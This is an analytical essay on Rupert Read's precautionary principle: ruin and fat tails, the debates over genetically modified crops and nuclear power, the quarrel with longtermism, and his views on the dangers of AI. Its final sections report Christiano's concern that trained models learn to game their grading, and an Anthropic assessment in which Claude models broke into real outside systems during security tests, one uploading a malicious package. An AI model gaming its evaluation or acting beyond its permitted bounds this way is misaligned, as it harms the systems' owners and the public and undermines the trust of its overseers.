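# Rupert Read on precaution and advanced AI

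## Read's precautionary principle and the avoidance of ruin

Rupert Read, a British environmental philosopher, doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. But in *What is to be done?*, the abstract of his keynote for the University of Vienna's 2024 conference *AI and the Planet in Crisis*, he wrote that present-day AI is immensely dangerous and that it is insane for the world to leave it largely unregulated. He has written far more about climate change and risk in general than about AI. His main contribution to the study of risk is a version of the precautionary principle, the rule that if an action might cause grave and widespread harm, those who want to take it must show that it is safe.

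Read worked on the philosophy of language before he turned to risk. His doctoral thesis at Rutgers University used Ludwig Wittgenstein's work to approach puzzles about rules and induction, and he still draws on Wittgenstein when he argues about unknown risks. In 2000 he and Alice Crary edited *The New Wittgenstein*, a collection that reinterprets Wittgenstein's work. He taught at the University of East Anglia until 2023 and sat on Norwich City Council for the Green Party from 2004 to 2011. In 2018 he declared his support for Extinction Rebellion, a direct-action climate movement, and he spoke for it on national news programmes during its London protests of April 2019. He now co-directs the Climate Majority Project, which promotes a more moderate climate activism that many people could join.

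### What the principle requires

Precaution entered European environmental policy in the 1970s. Its most famous statement is in the Rio Declaration, which United Nations members agreed in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a mild form of precaution, because it allows governments to act before harm is proven but doesn't require anyone to prove that a new product is safe.

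Read co-wrote the 2014 working paper *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* with the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb (author of *The Black Swan*), the mathematician Raphael Douady, and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. They argue that an action with "a suspected risk of causing severe harm to the public domain", meaning general health or the global environment, "should not be taken in the absence of scientific near-certainty about its safety". The burden of proof, they add, "falls on those proposing an action, not those opposing it".

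Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, complained that this changes the spirit and the letter of the original. He is right about Rio, but the reversed burden of proof was not new in 2014. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes it from the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998. The 2014 paper differs from Wingspread mainly in scope. The Wingspread rule covers any threat to human health or the environment, whereas Taleb and Read's group reserve theirs for harm that is systemic, meaning it spreads through connected systems, and that could end in ruin.

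Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing, or a species goes extinct. When the worst outcome falls short of ruin, the authors want ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Precaution can still count in such cases, but it has to be weighed against other considerations, which it does not in a case of ruin. They point out that there was a precautionary case of this weaker kind against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive.

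Read and his co-authors reject cost-benefit analysis for ruin because they treat its harm as infinite. They measure harm by the destruction added up over the time it lasts, and ruin lasts for ever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. But the Earth will not stay habitable for ever even if humanity behaves perfectly, so by their measure the loss of its future is arguably immense but finite. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then still matter a great deal, but a one-in-a-trillion chance might not. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2014) says he would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth for an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power.

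Read and his co-authors use the shape of probability distributions to identify which activities could plausibly cause ruin. When harm has a fat-tailed distribution, rare extreme events account for much of the total. Wealth is fat-tailed, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, whereas human weight is thin-tailed, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. More formally, let S be the sum of n independent losses from the same distribution, and let M be the largest of them. In the fat-tailed distributions they have in mind, the ratio P(S > x) / P(M > x) approaches 1 as x grows, which means that an enormous total is nearly always due to a single loss.

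Connections between the parts of a system help produce such tails. Independent local shocks tend to average out, but when banks depend on one another, one failure sets off the next. Economic data from the 1980s onward looked so calm that economists called the period "the great moderation", and the calm misled people who relied on it until the crash of 2008. The paper combines the two distinctions as follows.

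| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

The burden of proof shifts because conclusive evidence of ruin would arrive too late to use. Read and O'Riordan argue in *The precautionary principle under fire* that scientists train themselves to avoid false alarms, which is a good habit in a laboratory, but that a missed alarm can do far more harm when the stakes are high. They note that nobody would board a plane on a 99% consensus that it was safe, and that even a 20% consensus that humans are changing the climate would be reason enough for deep worry.

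The sources differ on how much proof is enough. The 2014 paper requires "near-certainty". *Are some risks just too big to take?*, the University of East Anglia's profile of Read's work, requires advocates of an action to show that the risk of ruin is zero, if an alternative without that risk exists. Nobody can show that a risk is exactly zero. In *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham fault the Rio wording for mentioning "full scientific certainty", arguing that such certainty never occurs, so the principle would always seem relevant. A literal demand for zero risk has the same defect, so near-certainty is the better reading.

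### The arithmetic of repeated risk

The paper has a second argument against accepting small chances of ruin, and it does not depend on infinite harm. If an activity carries a probability p of ruin each time, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after 69 years, about 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. In the paper's own example, a risk of one in ten thousand, the decline takes longer, but the chance of survival still falls to 37% after ten thousand exposures. For any fixed p above zero, it tends to zero as n grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

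That conclusion depends on p staying the same. Let the risk start at 1% and halve every year, so that it runs 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × … ≈ 0.98.

The yearly risks add up to only 2%, so the total chance of ruin can never exceed 2%. In general, as long as no single year brings certain ruin, the chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero exactly when the sum of the yearly risks is finite. If the risk declines too slowly for the sum to be finite, ruin is eventually certain, but it can take a very long time. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, yet the chance of lasting a million years is about 87%.

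The formula also treats p as a known property of the activity, but p often reflects someone's uncertainty about the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk of ruin every year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is about 57%, not 37%. That chance never falls below 50%, however long the period, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless.

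None of this justifies taking the same gamble repeatedly. Read and his co-authors anticipate the defence that a particular risk is a one-off, and reply that whatever made this one reasonable will make the next one reasonable too. That is a good reply to someone who sets no limit on risk, but it has less force against a society that limits the total risk of ruin it will ever run, or that has good reason to expect the risk to shrink as it learns. They would say that we can learn only from local failures, not from ruin. That is true, but small trials and near misses are local failures. The arithmetic therefore rules out running ruinous risks at a steady rate forever, but it doesn't rule out every small risk on its own. To forbid each of those, they have to return to the claim that ruin is infinitely harmful.

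### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

The paper tests the principle on two technologies that environmentalists often oppose together, and reaches opposite verdicts. A nuclear accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the damage at length and its scale is much smaller than global. A government can therefore weigh costs and benefits plant by plant. The verdict holds only for modest amounts of nuclear power: in large quantities, the authors write, we should worry about unseen risks and invoke the principle, and they add a caution about waste that stays toxic for hundreds of thousands of years. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry body had paid him for lecturing on risk in 2011.)

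Genetically modified crops, in contrast, fall "squarely" under the principle. The project page for *The Precautionary Principle*, by Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, narrows the target to transgenic crops, which carry genes transferred from another organism. The group argues that modified plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two, so the change is irreversible and its effects have no boundary. Farmers also plant these crops over huge areas. In 2014 almost 90% of American maize was genetically modified, and maize derivatives are found throughout processed food, so a mistake would reach nearly everyone. Traditional breeding, they argue, worked slowly and locally, and harmful varieties died out before they spread far. Engineering a plant from the top down skips this gradual selection, and they infer that the resulting harms have fat tails.

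Read and his co-authors give little weight to the food that genetically modified crops might provide. They say that defending the crops by citing the risk of famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They add that hunger has other remedies, such as burning less maize as fuel.

Critics mostly dispute the premise that harm from these crops could become global, not the mathematics. Tagliabue denies that any crop plant, modified or not, can spread uncontrollably across the planet. He also denies that modified crops have a special link with monoculture, since unmodified oil palms cover vast areas of Indonesia. The Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, points out that no plant species grows everywhere, that adapting a crop to a region takes many genes, and that no known mechanism could move genes on the scale required. Novella accepts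 something close to zero tolerance for risks to civilisation and disagrees only about the biology. He considers invasive species far riskier than modified crops, and says the ecosystems they devastate settle into a new balance instead of collapsing.

Taleb and his co-authors reply with what they call the carpenter fallacy. To learn how long a gambler will last at roulette, one asks a probabilist, even one who could not build the wheel. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb but does not agree with everything he writes, quoted this reply with approval. But it supports less than they need it to. A probabilist can calculate the gambler's prospects only after somebody has established which numbers are on the wheel. Similarly, it takes biology to establish whether a crop can do harm on a planetary scale. Taleb and his co-authors partly concede this, since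 their own test for systemic risk is to examine how the connections in a system would carry harm.

Read and his co-authors can appeal to the burden of proof, since "no known mechanism" is only an absence of evidence and biologists' models leave out whatever biologists have not yet discovered. Read and O'Riordan add that twenty years of growing modified crops is a negligible time on an ecological scale. Yet the same could be said of any new plant. The Parrott Lab and Tagliabue both make this point, and Tagliabue notes that breeders have used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with the same traits as transgenic ones, yet hardly anyone worries about them. Read and O'Riordan reply that opponents of genetic modification need not approve of radiation breeding either. That is consistent, but it extends the prohibition to plants that people have eaten for decades, and it suggests that "suspected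 risk" has no clear lower limit. The critics have the stronger argument about the crops, but their objections do not undermine the principle itself, which would still apply to a technology whose harm really could spread everywhere.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objects to precaution more generally. He argues that the strong form of the principle is paralysing because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on genetically modified food might prevent an ecological accident, but it might also lead to deaths in poor countries that "golden rice", a variety engineered to supply vitamin A, could have prevented. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Every option carries risks, and people think that precaution favours one option only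 because they ignore some of those risks.

The 2014 paper also answers an everyday version of the charge, that by its logic nobody should ever cross a road. It replies that people do not cross blindfolded and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to others. Road deaths across a population have thin tails and cannot add up to extinction. The principle requires only that the risks of innovation "must not extend to the entire system". Read and Burnham add that precaution can also call for action, such as doing research or adopting a safer technology.

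This argument works against the rule that Sunstein was attacking. He had defined the strong principle as one that makes governments regulate any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Most of his examples involve no ruin on either side. One is a limit on arsenic in drinking water that might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred, at a cost of over $200 million. Taleb and Read's group would leave that decision to cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein has since moved some way towards them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he endorsed special precautions against catastrophe. In *Maximin* (2020), he listed fat tails among the conditions that can make it attractive to eliminate the worst case, though he still thought this a terrible general rule for regulators.

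Sunstein's objection still applies when there is a possible catastrophe on both sides, as in the paper's own example of nuclear power. The authors would cap nuclear power to keep its risks local. If the cap leads to more coal burning, and if climate change could itself be ruinous, as Read believes, then the cap lowers one risk of ruin and raises another. The remark about crossing the road does not resolve this conflict. Treating ruin as infinite harm makes the problem worse, because if every option carries some chance of ruin, however slight, then every option has an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them. The principle then leads to the paralysis Sunstein described, even though limiting it to risks of ruin was supposed to prevent that.

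Read and his co-authors have some replies. They hold that certain risks are so remote that we can treat them as zero, as with the countless small natural variations that life on Earth has survived. They also prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention, because interventions have unforeseen side effects. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and it counts against releasing one novel organism to control another, for example. It does not settle the nuclear case, because shutting down reactors is a removal that might still make things worse. The proviso in the University of East Anglia profile, that the burden of proof is absolute only where a ruin-free alternative exists, is more useful. With it, the principle gives a clear answer when there is such an alternative and no longer forbids everything when there isn't.

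In the others, the natural fix is to choose the option with the lowest overall chance of ruin. This preserves the priority Read gives to avoiding ruin, since no ordinary benefit could justify increasing its chance, and it avoids the problem with infinities. But it requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities, and Read and his co-authors designed their principle for situations in which reliable probabilities are missing. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which cites the 2014 paper, meets the same difficulty. When nobody can assign probabilities, removing the worst case is tempting but may create uncertain risks of its own. Halting a technology, AI included, can have that effect, so anyone arguing from ruin has to examine the halt as well as the technology.

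## How Read reasons when probabilities are unknown

Read thinks we rarely have even a rough idea of how likely the gravest threats are. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* (2017), he calls using numbers to measure risk "a founding delusion", except where objective probabilities exist, as in an honest casino. He also rejects the Bayesian alternative, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, because that number may not match the real level of risk. He thinks that outside the casino we are mostly in deep uncertainty, where we cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes or even list them all.

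He illustrates the difference in *Uncertainty the philosophical problem of our time*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. A bag holds 25 red balls and 25 black ones. If you draw a red ball and keep it out, the chance that the next is black rises to 25 in 49, so an even-money bet on black becomes a good one. You can work this out only because you know what was in the bag at the start. We know the climate's starting conditions only partly, and our actions change the system in ways we can't foresee.

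Read argues that precaution against threats with no known upper limit is often necessary in its own right, whereas most people regard precaution as a stopgap until the science is complete. His reason is that part of the uncertainty will never go away. An economic forecast can bring about what it predicts, or prevent it, once people act on it. Nobody can fully predict an invention without already having invented it. The future climate depends on similarly unpredictable human choices. Even at a given level of greenhouse gases, it will depend on whether people cut down or restore the Amazon rainforest.

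This shows that we can't be certain, but not that rough probabilities are worthless. Read himself accepts that we can learn something from actuarial tables about the danger of crossing a road. Many cases fall between the known odds of a roulette wheel and total ignorance, and an estimate as loose as "between 1% and 20%" can be enough to rule out a gamble. Read also makes a separate moral argument that it is wrong to expose other people to certain kinds of harm, even when we can calculate the odds.

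### Climate change as the model case

Read argues that if climate models are unreliable, governments have more reason to act, though opponents of climate policy often cite that unreliability as a reason to wait. An unreliable model can be wrong in either direction, and the less we know, the harder it is to rule out a disastrous outcome. He compares the climate to a volcano that a pollutant is destabilising. Even if we had no clear idea how likely or how bad an eruption would be, it would be irresponsible to keep releasing the pollutant.

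In *Climate models and precautionary measures* (2015), Norman, Read and colleagues ask what the right policy would be if there were no reliable models. They answer that we should still cut emissions, because in a system we understand poorly, harm grows faster than the dose. Suppose, for example, that damage rises with the square of warming. Three degrees of warming for certain would do 9 units of damage. An equal chance of one degree or five has the same average warming, but the expected damage is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 units, so the added uncertainty increases expected damage by almost half.

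The result depends on the shape of the curve. If damage levelled off as warming increased, more uncertainty would lower the expected damage. Doubts about a model might also reduce the average warming we expect, which could cancel the effect. Norman and colleagues present accelerating harm as a general feature of fragile systems, but two years later Read and O'Riordan argued that some toxic substances may do more harm at low doses than at high ones. For instance, a high dose of radiation kills a cell, whereas a lower dose may turn it cancerous. So someone has to establish the shape of the curve for each threat. Accelerating harm is a standard assumption for climate damage, and Read's argument works well in that case.

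He also assumes that the possible loss is open-ended and the cost of avoiding it relatively small. Both points are disputed. In response to the paper by Taleb and Read's group, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2015) asked whether climate change threatens global ruin at all. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), calls the effects of climate change on poor countries a colossal injustice but finds it hard to see how they could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Read thinks collapse is the likely result of business as usual, and describes the harm from lost economic growth as comparatively trivial. The political theorist David Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, points out that slower growth leads to deaths in places that need growth to raise life expectancy. Precaution can guide decisions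 if we accept Read's view of the stakes, but it can't show that his view is correct.

Read proposes a second-order precautionary principle, under which we should avoid creating situations where we would need the original precautionary principle. Manufacturers once filled refrigerators with chlorine compounds that damaged the ozone layer. Read writes that if they had used bromine instead, the ozone would have disappeared before anyone had time to save it. He concludes that we should introduce new substances on a small scale and spread them very slowly, and that we should test technologies that can spread by themselves for a very long time in closed conditions. He accepts that this would seriously slow technological progress.

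### Which threats count?

If precaution needs no probabilities, it's unclear what stops people from using an imagined catastrophe to rule out any action. The statistician and climate sceptic William Briggs put this objection to Norman, Read and colleagues in *Attack Of The Black Swans From Outer Space* (2015). In his example, hostile aliens might detect our electronic emissions and exterminate us. Nobody can prove that they won't, so by the logic of precaution we should switch off everything that runs on electricity.

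Read replies with an argument from *On Certainty*, the notes Wittgenstein wrote in the last years of his life. Wittgenstein observes that someone who believes he has flown from America to England in the past few days cannot simply be mistaken about it. If he were wrong, we would suspect a mental disturbance, not an error. Our beliefs that we have hands and that the Earth is more than half a century old have a similar standing. We can't test them scientifically, because any test would take beliefs of that kind for granted. Doubt therefore has limits, since "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty." Someone who tried to doubt everything would have no certainties to rely on in doubting anything. A particular doubt also needs grounds to make sense.

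Read argues that a threat needs grounds before precaution applies to it, because guarding against every conceivable disaster would be like doubting everything. His example of a threat without grounds is a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth for some unknown slight. He admits he has no formula for separating mad threats from credible ones, and calls it a matter of "art/judgement". He says the distinction is itself basic knowledge, too fundamental to rest on a rule.

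That rules out both the pumpkin and Briggs's aliens. The greenhouse effect has a known physical mechanism, which helps explain why the Earth's surface is warmer than the Moon's, and Norman and colleagues shift the burden of proof only after someone has shown that an effect is large enough to matter. The harder cases are threats whose credibility informed people dispute, such as genetically modified crops. Wittgenstein's certainties are beliefs that no sane person around us questions, so they can't settle such disputes. They can also be wrong about technology. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein wrote that we all believe it is impossible to get to the Moon, but astronauts landed there in 1969, 18 years after he died.

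Runciman's objection is harder to answer than Briggs's. Tony Blair had defended the invasion of Iraq by arguing that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction. Runciman concluded that precaution "can be used to justify anything", since it recommended both care and boldness. Read replies that we can tell mad threats from sane ones. But many serious people shared the fear of Iraqi weapons, which was false but not mad. Read could reply better that a terrorist attack would not end civilisation, as Runciman himself says, and that an invasion is the kind of drastic intervention Read's principle discourages.

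Read therefore sets several conditions for applying the precautionary principle, but no numerical threshold. The science must indicate a real possibility of very great harm, not just a logical one. People must be able to do something about it, so he says the principle would not apply to an asteroid storm too vast to resist. A ruin-free alternative must also exist, a condition he repeats in the Philosophers' Magazine essay. Yet he also says that we can refuse new forms of pollution "without requiring any evidence at all" that they do harm, which seems to contradict his demand for grounds. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat novelty as a ground in itself. Read and O'Riordan call novelty that threatens disaster the principle's "natural home", since we already know that many familiar things are safe. This rule is workable for a new chemical that would soon be everywhere, but people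 can still disagree about how novel something is and whether the disaster it threatens is a real possibility.

### The quarrel with longtermism

Of the views that rely on calculation, Read mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time, or the key one. MacAskill defends the milder version, that it is a key priority, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Michael Plant (2023), reviewing the book, identifies three premises in MacAskill's argument: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill also recommends choosing by expected value, which weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as cost-benefit analysis does.

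In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (2023), Read and Émile P. Torres open their attack on the book with a vision of 10⁴⁵ digital people living happily in computer simulations across the Milky Way. They argue that anyone who finds this future attractive and feasible must make protecting it a key priority and give much less attention to people alive today. For example, an action with one chance in 10³⁰ of making that future possible would add 10¹⁵ people in expectation, more than 100,000 times the number now alive.

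Read and Torres blame the idea that more of a good thing is always better. Imagine 100 people, each with 100 units of happiness. We could double everyone's happiness, for a total of 20,000 units, or add 20,000 people with one unit each, for a total of 30,000. They say that MacAskill must prefer the second option, which most people would find absurd. But Plant reports that MacAskill sets a "low but positive critical level", so that an extra life improves the world only if its happiness is above that level. If the level is higher than half a unit, the first option is better on his view. A weaker form of the objection still applies, because enough lives slightly above the level would outweigh the doubling.

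Read and Torres's last thought experiment compares two worlds. In World A, 20 billion people live all at once, wreck everything and party until the end. In World B, only a million people live in each generation, but humanity lasts another 300,000 years, for a total of 10 billion people. Read and Torres prefer B. They say longtermists would surely choose A, because it contains more happy people, and therefore "don't actually care about the future after all".

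Longtermists who replied online complained that the essay quotes nobody who prefers A, and that its talk of partying and wrecking biases the comparison. Some said they valued B's continuity themselves. One noted that a world of a million people would have drawbacks, such as less cultural variety. The thought experiment does show that theories that only add up happiness give no weight to whether people live all at once or one generation after another, as the philosopher Johann Frick had also argued. But it reveals little about what longtermists would do in practice, because a civilisation that survives could eventually have far more than 20 billion people. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that a risk-neutral person who wants to maximise total happiness should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

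Read and Torres also disagree with MacAskill about ignorance. They argue that centuries of trying to control nature have destabilised systems that nobody understood, so what we don't know should impress us more than what we do. MacAskill accepts that we are often in "deep uncertainty" about the future, and writes that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve the present day would have had little idea what to do. He compares us to an expedition into unknown country, which can still pack things that are useful almost anywhere. The actions he considers useful in this way include limiting climate change, preventing wars and preparing for pandemics. Read would hardly object to that list. Plant, who is not a longtermist, says that we already have reason to care about everything on it.

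### When expected value demands caution

Calculating can itself be a way of being careful. John Broome (2013) explains in *A Small Chance of Disaster* that the option most likely to turn out best may be the wrong one if it also carries a small chance of a great disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) makes it a rule of public debate that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. If L is the size of the loss and t is the largest expected loss we are willing to disregard, we can ignore a risk only when its probability is below t / L.

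Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that those who dismiss such a risk bear the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks for the same reason. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He doesn't say whether the equivalent of a flight would be a new model, a year of using one, or something else, and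 the total risk depends heavily on the answer.

Under Price's rule, we can ignore the Giant Pumpkin without appealing to Wittgenstein, because its probability is far below any sensible threshold. This works only if L is finite. If ruin is infinitely bad, as Taleb and Read's group hold in their paper, t / L is zero and we can no longer ignore the pumpkin. To apply the rule in the disputed cases, we also need a rough upper limit on the probability, which Read doubts that anyone can supply. But anyone who calls a threat credible is already making a loose judgement of its probability, even if they give no number.

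The two approaches give different answers when a gamble offers an enormous benefit. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving in the long run, and a technology would reduce that to 49% but make the future ten times as valuable if humanity survives. Expected value rises from 0.5 to 4.9, so someone who maximises it should accept. Read would refuse, because he thinks no benefit can justify a greater chance of ruin.

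The two approaches also lead to different choices while we remain ignorant. Someone who calculates will often pay for research, since better estimates lead to better choices, and will relax if the estimates come down. Read regards "we need more science" as a dangerous excuse for delay when the threat is grave, and would first stop adding to the danger. For artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, MacAskill wants to build up safety research so that we can act more wisely later, while Read and Torres ask why society should not "seek to impose moratoriums, instead". They cite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 that the safer course with some technologies was not to develop them, and who pointed to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. They don't say how long a moratorium should last or what would justify ending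 it.

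## What Read says about the dangers of AI

Read's fullest statement about AI is the abstract of his Vienna keynote, which is under 500 words long. He gave the talk online on 24 September 2024, as the last of seven keynotes. The University of Vienna programme links to a recording of the welcome address but not of Read's talk. The conference organisers, Bossert, Coeckelbergh and Möck (2024), summarised the talk in one sentence in *Healing a world in crisis*. They wrote that Read called for more radical changes and for keeping AI's harms in mind, and contrasted his scepticism with the hopes of speakers such as Daniel Kammen, who had described how AI could make transport more efficient.

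His other work adds little about the dangers of AI. His *Academic CV* (2025) lists a 2016 talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on the precautionary principle and existential risk, but no talk or paper with AI in its title. The *Writings* page of his website is mostly about climate, and the closest thing to AI on it is his essay with Torres on longtermism.

In the abstract, Read doubts that anyone will create "a genuine machine superintelligence". He holds that present systems are not intelligent at all and have less purpose of their own than an amoeba, and he thinks this makes them more dangerous. He also thinks people worry too much about AI consciously causing a catastrophe and too little about those who gain money and power from the technology.

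### Machine intelligence

Read gives "philosophical" and "broadly ecological" reasons for doubting superintelligence, but doesn't elaborate on either in the abstract. The philosophical reason probably concerns purpose. An amoeba moves towards food because its survival depends on it, whereas a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind most chatbots, has nothing at stake. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) similarly argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. The ecological reason could be that a civilisation already overstraining the planet won't be able to supply the energy and materials that superintelligence would need.

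Even if Read is right about purpose, that doesn't make superintelligence unlikely. The word refers to ability, which doesn't require a purpose of one's own. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 had no purpose of its own.

Read's claim that we have "nothing even worth calling artificial intelligence" looks weaker now. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof, also by an internal model, of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026),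 the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The models can't have copied these answers from their training data, because nobody knew them.

Read could reply that intelligence means more than solving problems, and that a truly intelligent being has to care about something. He can use the word that way, but then we learn nothing about what AI can do by calling it unintelligent. A better reply is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a proof is either valid or not, so success there doesn't show that AI will surpass people in nearly every intellectual task. The proofs therefore don't refute his doubt about superintelligence, but they make it hard to base that doubt on the weakness of present systems.

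Some of the people who know the technology best expect the opposite of what Read does. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Two months earlier, *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) noted that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hinton did not think the estimate unreasonable.

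These are judgements, and experts have misjudged AI before. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still need them. However, Christiano also gives a reason that Read's remark about the amoeba does not address. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model could learn to do this without having any purpose beyond what training gave it.

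Read's own approach to risk also means that his doubt about superintelligence should reassure him only so much. If "very doubtful" means a 5% chance of superintelligence, and one superintelligence in a thousand would lead to human extinction, the combined chance is 1 in 20,000. That is 500 times the one in ten million that Price suggested as a crude upper bound for such risks. Read distrusts numbers of this kind. But he and O'Riordan argued that even a 20% consensus on climate change would have been reason for deep worry, and it is hard to see why a warning from Hinton and Christiano should be less worrying.

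### "Stupid AI"

Read calls present systems "Stupid AI". He writes that they "hallucinate" the world instead of having any grasp of it, and that they are "intrinsically not 'aligned'". Alignment is the match between what an AI does and what people intend. He concludes that these systems are immensely dangerous precisely because they are not intelligent.

Others have argued this way before Read. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop replied to the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that machines might improve themselves until they surpassed us. Bishop thought Hawking was wrong to worry about that but right that the widespread use of autonomous machines was an existential danger. Maden (2024) writes in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett also held that the real danger is AI's incompetence.

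Events in 2026 tested the idea. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

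This is close to what Read described. The models didn't need any ambition beyond finishing the task, and they did harm because they mistook the real world for an imaginary one. But "stupid" is misleading, because breaking into a computer system takes skill, and the models' failure was in judging whether to carry out the task.

The incidents also count against part of what Read says about language models. He sees "no prospect" of AI getting a purchase on reality until researchers drop their "obsession with LLMs". The incidents support him if he means that such models don't reliably understand their situation. But if he means that they can't act on the world, the incidents show that they can, at least on the computer networks that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on.

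His word "precisely" is also too strong. A pocket calculator isn't intelligent either, and it's harmless. The danger comes from combining great ability with poor judgement and then using the result everywhere. A lack of intrinsic purpose doesn't make a system unaligned either. An aircraft's autopilot has no purposes of its own, but it usually does what the pilot intends. Engineers have to test a given AI to find out whether it does what people intend, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they can't yet take this for granted.

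### Those who profit

Read thinks the danger from those who profit from AI, "either consciously or unconsciously", is "probably under-hyped". He calls AI a "self-accelerating catalyst" of crises in this respect. He doesn't spell out the process, but a company could earn money from AI, spend it on larger models and on lobbying against rules, and so earn more. This could happen without anyone in the company wishing for a catastrophe or the AI improving itself.

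The writer Naomi Klein describes one version of this in an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). She argues that the race to build ever larger models has given the fossil fuel industry a lifeline just as markets for renewable energy were emerging. In her view, technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state support one another, partly because technology companies sell governments AI that often doesn't work well. *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2025) extends the complaint to culture, arguing that companies turn the writing they train their models on from a public good into a private one.

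Paul Kingsnorth, who endorsed one of Read's books, criticises AI more sweepingly. The Ecological Citizen's *Opposing the machine* (2026) describes him as seeing AI as the latest stage in modernity's quest for mastery over life and death. Read's claim is easier to test because he names particular trends that AI may be making worse.

Companies racing for revenue have a motive to release AI systems before they understand them, so greed makes an accident more likely. Read's attention to profit is therefore no reason to play down the danger from AI itself. Torres, whom Read names as an influence on the talk, is more suspicious than Read is of people who warn about extinction. In columns for Truthdig, Torres accuses the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety, an accusation Read does not make in the talk's abstract.

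### Routes to catastrophe

Read writes that Stupid AI "could quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity". Massively diminishing humanity would count as ruin only if humanity could never recover. He lists ways Stupid AI could cause such harm but does not say which would amount to ruin.

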